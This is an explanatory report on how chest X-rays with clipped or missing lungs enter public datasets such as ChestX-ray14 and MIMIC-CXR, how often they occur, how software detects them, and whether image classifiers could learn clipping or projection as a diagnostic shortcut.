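# Cropped lungs in public chest X-ray datasets, and what classifiers and image generators learn from them

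## What is a cropped chest X-ray, and how does one get into a public dataset?

A chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, is a picture of the shadows that the lungs, heart, ribs and diaphragm cast on a detector when an X-ray beam passes through the body. In a frontal view, the beam travels from front to back or back to front, and the lungs appear side by side. In a lateral view, it travels from one side to the other. Chest radiographs account for 40% of the 3.6 billion imaging studies that hospitals and clinics perform each year, according to *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of poor-quality chest images.

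Since 2017 several hospitals have opened large collections of these images to researchers, who use them mainly to train classifiers and generative models. A classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each diagnosis on a list, such as pneumonia or pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). A generative model, or generator, produces new images that resemble those in its training set.

Some frontal chest X-rays in these collections are clipped, meaning that part of the lungs lies outside the field of view (the part of the body that the stored image shows). In the most extreme cases, called one-lung images, one lung is entirely or almost entirely missing from the image.

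### What a complete image shows

A frontal chest X-ray should show the whole rib cage. Radiology Masterclass' *Chest X-ray Quality*, a teaching page, lists the landmarks to check: the first ribs at the top, the outer edges of the ribs at the sides, and the costophrenic angles, the sharp corners at the bottom where the diaphragm meets the chest wall. The similar audit standard in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Adapted Anatomical Image Criteria for PA Chest Radiography* requires both apices (the tips of the lungs), the whole rib cage above the diaphragm, and the lateral costophrenic angles. *CXReasonAgent* (2026), which presents an AI agent for reading chest X-rays, uses much the same test, passing an image for "inclusion" only if the apices, the lateral rib margins and both angles are fully visible. The test is strict enough that an image missing a centimetre of one angle fails, as does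 one missing the entire left lung.

Radiographers, who take the images, do not repeat every one that falls short. Radiology Masterclass advises that a repeat is not always necessary if the first image can still answer the clinical question. An image meant to confirm where a feeding tube ends may still show this without the right apex. A repeat also exposes the patient to a second dose of radiation, causes some delay, and may turn out no better. *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* points out that a radiographer or better equipment can often do little to improve portable images of people on life support. It also mentions severely hyperinflated lungs, whose bases may not fit in the image however careful the radiographer is. Departments usually do not archive the images they reject, so the incomplete ones on file are largely those that somebody judged good enough.

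### How a lung goes missing

The oldest cause of cropping is the patient's position. A patient who can stand faces the detector, and the beam enters from behind, which gives a posteroanterior (PA) image. If the patient cannot stand, the radiographer usually brings a mobile machine to the bed and places the detector behind the patient's back. The beam then passes from front to back, which gives an anteroposterior (AP) image. In an AP image, the heart is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) notes that this shadow should not be mistaken for an enlarged heart. The shoulder blades also tend to overlap the lungs in an AP image, while in a PA image they lie outside them.

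A patient's position is hard to correct at the bedside, and if the patient slumps or lies at an angle, a shift of a few centimetres can put the edge of a lung beyond the detector. *PadChest-GR* (2024), which describes a re-annotated part of the Spanish PadChest collection, attributes the lower quality of images from bedridden and intensive-care patients to immobility and poor positioning. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) state in *MIMIC-CXR* that images in their Boston collection may "unintentionally omit anatomy". Portable AP examinations account for 126,292 images, a third of that collection, but roughly half of its frontal images, because examinations of standing patients usually add a lateral view.

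Collimation means narrowing the X-ray beam before the exposure so that it strikes only the region of interest. Radiographers are supposed to do this because it protects the patient. But if they set the opening too narrow or off centre, part of a lung receives no X-rays, and later processing cannot recover the missing part.

"Collimation" can also be digital. "Electronic collimation" means cropping the image after the exposure. It belongs to a third group of causes, cropping that happens between the machine and the file a researcher opens. The American Society of Radiologic Technologists' *Use of Post-Exposure Shuttering, Cropping and Electronic Masking in Radiography* (2018), an advisory opinion without the force of law, allows radiographers to mask large bright regions that automatic processing has failed to mask. It treats removing any anatomy as outside their scope of practice, because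 that anatomy is part of the patient's permanent record.

Practice is looser than that might suggest. Guðjónsdóttir and Hannesdóttir (2019), in *The unnecessary dose behind cropped radiographs*, checked workstations in three Icelandic imaging departments and found that radiographers had cropped 32 of 121 chest images (26%). The crops removed 16.5% of the image area on average and 39% at most. Only the X-ray machine's own workstation showed the cropped area, so nobody who received the final file could have known about it. Guðjónsdóttir and Hannesdóttir measured area and radiation dose, not how many crops cut into the lungs, and they thought part of the discarded area in chest images probably lay outside the patient's body.

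Chest X-rays can also be cropped when they are published or when they are copied from publications. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers were short of images and took them from wherever they could. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (2020) describes images gathered from teaching websites and journal articles, some extracted from PDF files, with no control over what was done to them after they left the hospital's archive. An author who wants to show a lesion in one lung has a good reason to crop the image to that lung. *COVID-19-CT-CXR* (2020) used software to extract figures from open-access articles and split compound figures into separate panels. A split in the wrong place would presumably cut off a strip of the chest, but neither paper reports how often either kind of cropping happened.

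Researchers can also clip the lungs in preprocessing, when they resize images for a model. *Weakly Supervised Tuberculosis Localization in Chest X-rays through Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a common method, which is to shrink each image to 256 × 256 pixels and keep the central 224 × 224. This removes 16 pixels from every side, or 23% of the area. If the image has little background around the lungs, the crop cuts off the costophrenic angles or the outer edge of the lungs. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020), which compares models across several public datasets, centre-crops images that are not square to avoid stretching them. An original of 3000 × 2000 pixels, a typical size, would lose a third of its long side.

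Other pipelines rely on segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to the lungs and the software crops to a box around them. If the model misses one lung, the box surrounds only the other. *POLCOVID* (2022), which documents a Polish collection, mentions radiographs whose poor quality left one or both lungs "mostly or entirely undetected". *CIRCA* (2022), which describes a system for COVID-19 diagnosis, reports discarding 159 images with poor segmentation, some of which captured a single lung badly. Most of the 159 were labeled pneumonia, so failed crops may not affect all diagnoses equally. To guard against such failures, *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) excluded any image whose crop was less than half the original size. This rule should catch many boxes drawn around one lung, but it would miss a crop that had lost only the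 outer third of a lung.

### Trimmed borders and white lungs

When segmentation works, the result is border trimming, which removes empty margins, or arms and neck, but no lung. *Deep learning for understanding multilabel imbalanced Chest X-ray datasets* (2022) aimed for this by cropping to the lung masks and adding the area underneath the lungs in case it held signs of disease. A trimmed image and a clipped one may have the same dimensions and look equally tight, but only the trimmed one still shows all the landmarks (first ribs, outer rib edges and both costophrenic angles).

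The same landmarks help with a lung that is in the frame but hard to see. Air-filled lung looks dark on a radiograph, but fluid, collapse or dense infection can turn a whole side white. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, reproduce a report on one such patient, with "near complete opacification of the right lung" and a catheter draining the space around it. The right side of this patient's chest is in the frame and looks white because of disease, though a hurried viewer or a segmentation model that looks for dark regions may find only one lung. An image can look similar after a pneumonectomy, the surgical removal of a lung. The lung is gone, but that side of the rib cage is still in the frame. Neither image is clipped, and a classifier that responds to a white side of the chest is picking up something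 a radiologist would also want to know about.

### The four large datasets

Most research on chest X-ray models draws on four collections, which differ in age, origin and format. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) introduced the first in *ChestX-ray8*, with eight disease labels, which the extended version, ChestX-ray14, increased to fourteen. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) introduced *CheXpert*, from Stanford. MIMIC-CXR covers patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department of a Boston hospital and includes their other chest X-rays from the same years. PadChest comes from a hospital near Alicante in Spain. The counts of frontal images below come from *CheXmask* (2023), a project to outline the lungs and heart in public datasets, which derived them from each collection's own records.

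| Dataset | Origin | Images | Frontal images | File format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland, 1992–2015 | 112,120 from 30,805 patients | All | Bitmaps resized to 1024 × 1024 pixels |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California, 2002–2017 | 224,316 from 65,240 patients | 187,825 | JPEG, in original and reduced size |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 from 65,379 patients | 243,334 | DICOM, with a separate JPEG version |
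| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, 2009–2017 | 160,868 from about 67,000 patients | 96,287 | PNG, not resized |

Hospitals store X-rays as DICOM files, which hold the image together with details of the examination. JPEG and PNG copies hold little more than the pixels, so information such as the projection has to be supplied in a separate table. According to the documentation, the conversions changed brightness, resolution or compression but did not crop the images. All four collections also came from hospital archives, not journal figures. The clipping therefore most likely happened at the hospital, through positioning, collimation or cropping at the workstation. Researchers may then clip more during preprocessing.

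Johnson and colleagues did not screen the Boston images for completeness either. They removed a few pictures of other body parts but otherwise did no filtering, because they thought methods should cope with the variation of daily practice. *Instruction-Guided Lesion Segmentation for Chest X-rays with Automatically Generated Large-Scale Dataset* (2025) later excluded MIMIC-CXR frontal images with "severe anatomical truncation", among other faults. Screening is feasible for smaller collections. The curators of the Polish dataset inspected every image by eye and removed those with incomplete lungs.

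### Labels that come from reports

Training a classifier requires a label for each diagnosis on each image. Having radiologists re-read several hundred thousand images would take too long, so most of the labels in all four datasets come from reports that radiologists had already written. Wang and colleagues searched the text for disease names and filtered out the negated ones. Irvin and colleagues wrote a program for CheXpert that finds each mention of a condition in the report's summary, uses rules to class it as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label per condition. Johnson and colleagues ran that program and a second one on the Boston reports. In PadChest, physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand, and a neural network trained on their work labelled the rest.

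These programs make mistakes. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show a Boston report in which the radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia, yet it was labeled positive for pneumonia. For clipped images, a bigger problem is that a report covers a whole examination, which often includes two or more images. The radiologist may have seen the left lung base on the lateral view, or compared the image with last week's. Rafferty and colleagues describe the resulting mismatch between the label and what a single image can show.

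The mismatch between image and report depends on when the lung was clipped. If part of the lung lay outside the detector, or a radiographer cropped the image before sending it on, the radiologist read the same clipped image that is in the dataset. If a researcher cropped the file later, the report describes anatomy that the image no longer shows. For example, an effusion at the left costophrenic angle keeps its label after a centre crop removes the angle, so the model has to learn "effusion" from an image that doesn't show it.

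The labels also carry almost no information about framing. None of CheXpert's 14 categories concerns image quality. Bustos and colleagues added a label, "Suboptimal", for reports in which the radiologist complained of deficient technique, but it does not separate a missing lung from any other fault. *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021) reports that radiologists labelled the 902 images in CheXpert's validation and test sets from the images themselves, but the labels for the 223,414 training images come from reports.

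### Shortcuts and confounders

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease. For example, someone could sort mail into bills and personal letters by checking for a window in the envelope. They would nearly always be right without reading the mail, but the method would fail when a friend reused an office envelope. Rafferty and colleagues list chest drains, breathing tubes and text markers as shortcuts for chest X-ray models. A missing lung could be a similar cue, but these examples are not evidence that any model uses it.

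Shortcuts often arise from a confounder, a factor that influences both how a radiographer takes an image and which diagnosis the image is labelled with. Severity of illness is the obvious candidate, because a very sick patient is more likely to have the X-ray in bed, where positioning is hard, and more likely to have pneumonia or an effusion. Bustos and colleagues name projection and patient position among the confounders that models can exploit. The source of an image can also be a confounder when a dataset takes its sick patients from one place and its healthy ones from another. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a recent review, warns about this practice in public datasets.

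Hyperinflated lungs are a sign of emphysema and are also the most likely to extend past the bottom of the image. In that one case, a clipped lung base would be some evidence of disease as well as a possible shortcut, though how much evidence would depend on the size of the detector and the care of the radiographer.

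## How common are clipped images, and how are they found?

The four large datasets have no labels for missing lungs, so counting clipped images requires looking through them or writing software that locates the lungs. In published counts, roughly 6% to 8% of frontal images have incomplete lungs. These counts cover only two of the four datasets, define "incomplete" in different ways, and do not separate images that lack one costophrenic angle from images that lack a whole lung.

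### Counts from two datasets

McBeth and Huo (2018), in *Chest X-Ray Quality Assurance Using Convolutional Networks*, tagged 1,000 random images from ChestX-ray14 by hand and reported that 6.1% were clipped. At that rate, the full collection would contain about 6,800 clipped images, though the true share could plausibly be between 5% and 8% given the sample size.

They mainly wanted to find out whether software could do the tagging. They trained a U-Net, a type of neural network common in medical imaging, to outline the lungs, and then used the outlines to classify each image as clipped or not. The original version, trained on a small Japanese collection called JSRT, agreed with the manual tags on 91% of images. An updated version, trained further on 18 hand-outlined images from ChestX-ray14, reached 94%. Only 61 of the 1,000 images were clipped, so a program that answered "not clipped" every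 time would have scored 93.9%. The updated version had higher sensitivity (the share of clipped images it found) but lower specificity (the share of complete images it passed). Its gain of about 30 images in 1,000 must therefore have come from the 61 clipped ones, so the original version probably missed around half of them.

In their conference abstract, McBeth and Huo do not report how much lung was missing, on which side, or with which diagnoses. Almost all of the 6.1% could be images missing only a centimetre of lung base.

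A much larger count from the same hospital's images gives separate figures for each edge. In *What patient positioning in chest X-ray is still acceptable?*, von Berg, Hergaarden and colleagues (2024) examined 64,315 PA images of standing adults from ChestX-ray8, the earlier version of the collection. Their software placed landmarks on the lung borders, drew a box around them and measured the distance from the box to each edge of the image. Seven radiologists and radiographers graded a sample of images, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that best separated "OK" from "unacceptable", which lay 1 to 6 mm inside the image. By this standard, 6.6% of the images were too narrow on at least one edge: 2.0% at the top, 2.3% at the bottom, and 1.0% and 1.5% at the two sides.

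An image that is missing a lung is also missing a side of the chest, so the side figures give a rough upper limit for one-lung images. If the software placed its landmarks correctly, at most about 2.5% of these PA images show only one lung. The true share is presumably much smaller, because the 2.5% includes every image in which a lung merely comes close to the edge.

For the same reason, the 6.6% includes some images that are not clipped. The software's typical error, roughly 3 mm at the top and sides and 6 mm at the bottom, was also about as large as the cut-offs. The readers also disagreed about what was acceptable. At the bottom edge, the cut-off that best fitted one reader's grades required 9 mm between the lung and the edge of the image, while those for two others allowed the lung to extend 6 mm past the edge. von Berg and colleagues also cite an audit of 116 images in which about half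 failed the requirement to show the whole rib cage when the auditors applied it strictly. Prevalence figures for clipping are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition used.

The close match between 6.1% and 6.6% is probably partly luck. McBeth and Huo drew from the whole dataset, including AP images taken at the bedside, where clipping should be more common. Von Berg and colleagues left those out but used a stricter criterion, and the two differences would tend to cancel.

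*CXReasonBench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on MIMIC-CXR, provides the newest and largest count. Its software, CheXStruct, outlines the anatomy in each image and applies fixed rules, one of which checks for the landmarks of a complete chest. Of 144,221 frontal images, 11,627 (8.1%) failed this check. The share may be higher because about half the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR are AP, but the difference in method could also explain it.

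The 144,221 images are what remained of 243,334 frontal images after two rounds of filtering. The accompanying paper, *CXReasonBench* (2025), describes a first round that removed 7,587 images, mostly because the software found too few anatomical structures or the picture was faulty. A second round, specific to this rule, removed another 91,526 images in which the two apices or the two lung bases lay at very different heights, or one lung was much wider than the other. Lee and colleagues meant these checks to catch segmentation errors, but a one-lung image would probably fail them too, so the 8.1% likely includes few or no one-lung images. If every removed image were complete, the share for the whole collection would be 4.8%, but it could be well above 8.1%, because images of poorly positioned patients are the most likely to confuse the software.

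*CXReasonAgent* reports that a manual review supported the software's measurements in 1,198 of 1,200 cases. This offers limited reassurance because only 100 of those cases concerned completeness, and all of them had already passed the filters.

The same data set an upper limit on the share of one-lung images in MIMIC-CXR. CheXStruct measures heart size only where it finds the outer edges of both lungs, and 184,169 images met that condition. One-lung images therefore make up at most a quarter of the frontal images, and surely far less.

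No one appears to have published a count of one-lung images in any of the four datasets, a breakdown of clipped images by diagnosis, or any count of clipped images for CheXpert or PadChest. For MIMIC-CXR, researchers could easily produce the breakdown by diagnosis without viewing the X-rays. Lee and colleagues released a file that lists the projection and the completeness result for each image, and it could be matched to the diagnosis labels.

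### Why ordinary segmentation fails on a missing lung

A segmentation mask has the same borders as its image, so when a lung runs off the edge, the mask stops there. A program could treat any mask that touches the border as a sign of clipping, and this should work reasonably well for a lung cut through the middle. But when a whole lung is missing from the image, it has no pixels to label, and the remaining lung may lie entirely inside the picture, so the check can miss it. The software finds only one lung, which may also happen when both lungs are in the picture but disease has turned one white.

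Training adds to the problem because models learn mostly from complete chests. *Chest X-ray Image Processing* (Bodritti, 2022), a master's thesis supervised partly at the imaging company Agfa, tested how much this matters. It started with a published lung segmenter that combines a U-Net with a variational autoencoder, which learns the usual range of lung shapes. Bodritti artificially clipped the JSRT images and filled the lost area with black so that the model had room to draw the missing part.

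After ordinary training, the model's average Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was only 0.33 for the left lung and 0.63 for the right. The model often labelled the black padding as lung, perhaps because air-filled lung is also dark. Training on images with parts blocked out helped a lot, and adding clipped and padded examples helped a little more. The best results came from removing the padding and changing the network so that its output extended 128 pixels beyond the input on every side. Bodritti attributes the improvement to removing the black area and its sharp edge, where the outlines from earlier versions often stopped.

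In another test, Bodritti mirrored complete images left to right, which barely changed the segmentation scores. Bodritti concluded that the network had not learned the anatomical differences between the two lungs. Such a network would have little basis for identifying which lung is missing from a one-lung image.

### Measuring how far a lung extends past the edge

Bodritti turned the wider network into a detector for clipping, which works in four steps:

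1. The network outlines both lungs, including any part it predicts outside the image.
2. The software draws a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that fits, around each lung.
3. It measures the distance from the sides of each box to the corresponding edges of the image. Distances outside the image are positive and distances inside are negative.
4. It takes the largest of these distances and compares it with a threshold.

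If the network predicts that the left lung extends 20 pixels beyond the picture, the image scores +20 and the software flags it as clipped. If both lungs fit inside the picture and the smallest gap between a lung and an edge is 12 pixels, the image scores −12 and is not flagged.

On the 528 images used for tuning, half of them clipped, the detector missed one clipped image in eight with the obvious threshold of zero. Lowering the threshold to −5, so that a lung predicted to end within 5 pixels of the edge also counts as clipped, raised the share found to 98% and increased false alarms only from about 2% to 3%. Bodritti then tested the detector on 256 JSRT images, again half clipped. It found all 128 clipped images and wrongly flagged 7 of the 128 complete ones, for an accuracy of 0.97.

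That figure would not hold for a hospital collection, even if the detector worked equally well there. Half of the test images were clipped, compared with about 6% in ChestX-ray14. Among 1,000 images with 61 clipped, the same error rates would produce 61 correct detections and about 51 false alarms. Nearly half of the flagged images would be complete. A researcher who counted flags would report a prevalence of 11%.

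The detector would probably not work equally well on all clipped images, either. The clips were made by cutting the edges off images of well-positioned patients, but real clipped images often show patients who are slumped, rotated or very ill. Bodritti warns that the network infers the part of the lung outside the picture from the shapes in its training data, and that this generalises poorly to disease or to a different way of taking the image. A one-lung image is the hardest case. The detector will flag it if the network draws any of the absent lung outside the picture, but will pass it as complete if the network draws none and the visible lung has room on every side. Bodritti gives one accuracy for all clips, so the thesis does not show how often one-lung images would be missed.

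### Screening a whole collection

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoQC, a free tool for catching many faults at once in large datasets. The researchers developed and tested it on 21,862 radiographs, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries. AutoQC corrects rotation, removes text from the image, trims the borders and marks doubtful images for review or exclusion.

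Selby and colleagues report under "Cropping" that 57.2% of radiographs (4,319 of 7,556) underwent cropping. This is the share of images that AutoQC itself trimmed, not the share that arrived with a lung cut off, and they found no case in which the trimming was inappropriate. The figure therefore shows how many images had margins to spare. It fits with von Berg and colleagues' finding that 61.1% of their images were framed too widely on at least one edge, about nine times as many as were framed too narrowly.

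AutoQC might still catch some clipped images indirectly. It checks the ratio between an image's sides, and Selby and colleagues set the limits at 0.85 and 1.48. A full chest is roughly square, so a picture cut down to one lung would usually fall outside that range. But the check misses one-lung images with normal proportions, which result when a patient sits too far to one side of a full-size detector. It also passes every file in ChestX-ray14, because they are all square. AutoQC's separate quality score responds to blur, low contrast, excessive sharpness and large leftover margins. Selby and colleagues do not list missing anatomy among the faults it detects.

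Their work also shows why anyone counting clipped frontal images has to remove the lateral ones first, since a program might otherwise mistake a lateral image for a chest with a single lung. File headers are not enough to identify lateral images. The description field named a projection in only 56.5% of the files they checked, and where it did, relying on it would have meant labeling a lateral image as frontal in 2.9% of cases.

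Other screens judge the lung mask instead of the image. *CIRCA* and *POLCOVID* both score a mask by averaging four properties and then set aside the outliers:

- eccentricity, or how elongated the mask is
- orientation, the angle between its long axis and the horizontal
- area, as a share of the whole image
- solidity, or how fully the mask fills the outline of a band stretched around it

This score is better suited to finding broken masks than one-lung images. A single lung is long and compact, so by the definitions in *CIRCA* it should score well on eccentricity and solidity, perhaps better than a normal pair with a gap in the middle. Its area may also look normal if the image is tightly cropped. Only its orientation should reliably score poorly, because one upright lung has a vertical long axis and the score is higher for a horizontal one. The measures are averaged, so a clean one-lung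 image might well pass.

The CheXmask project supplies a quality score with each of its lung masks, which cover all four large datasets. The score is calculated by a method called reverse classification accuracy. This method treats a new mask as correct, uses it to segment reference images whose true masks are known, and takes the best overlap as an estimate of the new mask's quality. Sorting a dataset by this score is an easy way to choose images for manual review. However, a low score can result from a white lung or a rotated patient as well as from clipping, and a clipped image may score well if the mask accurately outlines the visible part of the lung.

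For MIMIC-CXR, researchers can also reuse CheXStruct's results. *Instruction-Guided Lesion Segmentation for Chest X-rays with Automatically Generated Large-Scale Dataset* excluded images using CheXStruct's indicators of full chest visibility and its counts of detected structures. Researchers who do this have to decide whether to keep the 99,113 frontal images that CheXStruct filtered out before checking completeness. Keeping them would probably restore most of the one-lung images, but dropping them would remove 41% of the frontal images.

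## When does a missing lung become a shortcut?

A missing lung can become a shortcut only if the classifier can detect the clipping and the clipping is associated with a diagnosis in the training data. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for screening medical image collections, calls the first condition detectability and the second utility, meaning the amount of information an attribute gives about the label.

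An attribute does harm only if it is both detectable and useful to the model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, applied a later version of the method to 25,331 images of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign. The patient's skin colour had a detectability of 0.42 but a utility of zero, so a model would gain nothing from it. The original height of the image file met both conditions, with a detectability of 0.89 and a utility of 0.05, probably because it differs between cameras and clinics. It remained detectable even though every image had been resized and cropped to the same dimensions.

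Models can learn to detect clipping when developers train them to do so. *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* describes a commercial product that identifies the missing part, such as the left lung or the left apex. It also describes detectors for clipped apices and bases that hospital researchers built on a platform requiring no programming. No one seems to have measured whether a classifier trained only on diagnoses also learns to detect clipping.

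### From severe illness to a clipped image

No one has published a count of clipped images by diagnosis either, so the argument for the second condition depends on how the images are taken. Severe illness probably links clipping to diagnosis. Severely ill patients are more often imaged at the bedside in AP view, perhaps with worse framing, and are also more likely to have diagnoses such as pneumonia, effusion or edema (fluid in the lung tissue). Clipping and diagnosis would then occur together in the dataset although neither causes the other.

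There is good evidence that illness determines the projection. *The impact of technical factors on the chest radiographic findings in COVID-19* (Sobetwa, Griffith-Richards and colleagues, 2026) examined the admission X-rays of 100 adults with COVID-19 pneumonia at a Cape Town hospital. Of these, 91 were AP, and only 8 were PA with the patient standing. Four were satisfactory in depth of breath, exposure and rotation. The study did not assess framing.

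The link between bedside imaging and clipping is still a hypothesis, because no study appears to have compared clipping in AP and PA images directly. The nearest figures come from separate hospitals. In *Call to Action* (Jin, Gilotra and colleagues, 2022), radiology residents graded 500 portable chest X-rays in New York and found some anatomy missing in 115 (23%). *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, which used PA images, reports that the lung was not fully displayed in 36 of 499 examinations (7.2%). The rate is higher for the portable images, as expected, but the residents were also asked about anatomy hidden behind other objects, and the two groups of readers may have applied different standards.

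There are practical reasons to expect a link. Managers of radiographers told Jin and colleagues that some staff lacked the strength to move sick or heavy patients in intensive-care beds. Distance may also matter, because these patients are often imaged from 40 inches instead of the ideal 72, according to *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*. A rib 5 inches in front of the detector casts a shadow about 7% larger than its actual size at 72 inches and 14% larger at 40, so the chest takes up more of the detector and leaves less margin for error.

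Departments may also keep more of their bad bedside images. *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* cites an audit in which staff rejected 3% of portable chest X-rays, while most studies of chest X-rays in general found rejection rates of 4% to 15%. If radiographers retake clipped PA images but file clipped bedside ones, clipping will be more common among archived AP images even if it happens equally often in both projections.

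The CXReasonBench completeness file would allow a rough test of the link in MIMIC-CXR. PadChest would be less useful. It distinguishes AP images of patients lying down from upright ones, but its "Suboptimal" label, which Bustos and colleagues report for 1.8% of studies, is too broad to identify clipped images.

Even a strong link might not make clipping useful to a classifier. If clipping depends only on projection, clipped AP images show no more disease than other AP images, and a classifier that already recognises AP images gains nothing from detecting the missing lung. Clipping adds information only if it also varies with illness among bedside patients, for example because the sickest are the hardest to position. This seems likely, but it is a further assumption.

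### What the projection studies found

Projection itself meets both conditions. In *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, Yayan (2026) analysed 112,104 ChestX-ray14 images, 67,299 PA and 44,805 AP. Yayan compared the odds of each finding (the probability that its label is present divided by the probability that it is absent) between the two projections, adjusting for age and sex.

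| Finding | Odds in AP images relative to PA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.19 | 1.10 to 1.28 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 1.63 | 1.57 to 1.70 |
| Pleural effusion | 1.66 | 1.60 to 1.72 |
| Infiltration | 1.90 | 1.84 to 1.96 |
| Consolidation | 3.27 | 3.07 to 3.48 |

The true intervals are somewhat wider, because many patients have several images and the analysis treats each image as independent. The dataset contains no measure of severity, so Yayan could not separate the effect of sicker patients from that of the view itself. The view magnifies the heart and, in a patient lying down, can spread an effusion into a diffuse haze. A classifier can exploit the association whether it comes from severity or from the view.

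The direction of the association depends on the diagnosis. In *Addressing Chest Radiograph Projection Bias in Deep Classification Models*, Pereira, Rocha and colleagues (2023) found that in the same dataset only 12% of images labelled edema were PA, compared with 65% of those with no finding. For both fibrosis and hernia, the share was about 84%. If clipping is more common in AP images, it should be evidence for edema and against fibrosis.

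Pereira and colleagues also trained a classifier on the fourteen diagnoses in ChestX-ray14. They then trained a small network to predict projection from the classifier's internal features, without letting this training change the features. The small network reached an AUC of 0.993, higher than the classifier's AUC for any diagnosis. The classifier's features therefore contained information about projection that it could use for diagnosis, even though it had not been trained to recognise projection.

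The classifier's errors suggest that it used the projection as a cue. At the chosen threshold, it found 90% of edema cases in AP images but only 52% in PA images. For hernia, which is mostly labelled in PA images, it found 55% of cases in AP images and 82% in PA images. For effusion, which is split almost evenly between the projections, the two figures were within two percentage points of each other.

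The gap for edema might instead arise because edema is milder and harder to see in patients well enough to stand. Pereira and colleagues' second model provides partial evidence against this. They trained it to predict the diagnoses while penalising features that revealed the projection, and the AUC for projection fell to 0.61. The gap for edema shrank from 38 to 13 percentage points, which would be surprising if milder disease explained the whole gap. The gap for pneumonia stayed at 24 points, so projection information probably does not account for every difference.

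Results from two vendors' tools also point to more than one cause. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* reports that specificity for airspace disease (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) fell from about 95% on PA images to 82% on portable AP images for one tool, and from 94% to 86% for the other. We would expect more false alarms from a model that treats AP projection as a sign of illness. But the second tool also found fewer effusions on AP images, 45% compared with 72% on PA images. That shortcut should have made it find more, so bedside images are probably just harder to read.

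### A worked example

This invented example shows how much a classifier could gain from using clipping as a cue. A hospital has 10,000 images, of which 600 (6%) are clipped, close to the 6.1% counted in ChestX-ray14. The disease is present in 50% of the clipped images and 20% of the others.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Not clipped | 1,880 | 7,520 | 9,400 |
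| Total | 2,180 | 7,820 | 10,000 |

Clipping appears in 300 of 2,180 diseased images (13.8%) and 300 of 7,820 healthy ones (3.8%). The ratio of these shares, called the likelihood ratio, is 3.6, which is fairly strong evidence for a single cue. But a classifier that used only clipping would have an AUC of only about 0.55, because 86% of diseased images are not clipped and the cue doesn't help identify them. For a yes-or-no cue, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares, or 0.5 + (0.138 − 0.038) / 2.

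Suppose a classifier detects disease from the visible lung with an AUC of 0.85 and also learns to use clipping as a cue. The odds of disease are 1 to 1 in clipped images and 1 to 4 in the others, so the classifier learns to multiply the odds by four whenever it detects clipping. An image that would score 20% if complete scores 50% if clipped.

If the classifier's log-odds scores follow bell curves of equal width for diseased and healthy patients, the cue raises its overall AUC from 0.850 to 0.857, a change no one would notice. But at an alarm threshold of 50%, the classifier falsely flags about 5% of healthy patients with complete images and 23% of those with clipped ones. It also detects more of the true cases among clipped images, 77% compared with 42% among complete ones, because missing lung raises its disease score.

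At the first hospital this behaviour is statistically justified, since half of the clipped images show disease. Suppose a second hospital also has 600 clipped images in 10,000, but the disease rate is 20% whether or not an image is clipped. This could happen if most of the clipping came from careless cropping at the workstation rather than severe illness. The classifier still multiplies the odds of disease by four for a clipped image. Among the 480 healthy patients with clipped images, it raises about 111 false alarms, compared with 22 if it ignored the clipping. The overall AUC is 0.844, only 0.013 lower than at the first hospital, a drop most people would attribute to ordinary variation between sites.

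The AUC for clipped images alone would not reveal the problem either. The cue raises the score of every clipped image by the same factor, so their order doesn't change and the AUC remains 0.85. The harm is visible only in error rates at a fixed threshold or in a comparison of predicted and actual disease rates.

Clipping at these rates is less likely to make a model fail than projection is. Pereira and colleagues warn that a model relying on projection will most likely fail once the correlation is gone, because it never learned what the diseases look like. Projection divides ChestX-ray14 into groups of 60% and 40%, so a model can use it for every image. Clipping affects only about one image in sixteen, and the classifier still has to learn from visible disease in the rest. Clipping would do much more damage in a small dataset whose diseased images came mostly from cropped journal figures.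 *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a related shortcut, in which models predicted pneumonia or COVID-19 partly by recognising where an image came from.

### Labelled findings outside the frame

A missing lung can give a classifier a cue, as chest drains and text markers do, but it can also remove evidence from the image, which can itself lead the classifier to rely on shortcuts.

Jin and colleagues show two portable X-rays of one patient from the same day. The first is rotated and badly positioned, and cuts off the area where the left side of the heart meets the diaphragm. The second shows a large effusion on that side. If a dataset labelled the first image "effusion" because of what the second shows, a classifier would have to learn the diagnosis from an image that doesn't show the fluid.

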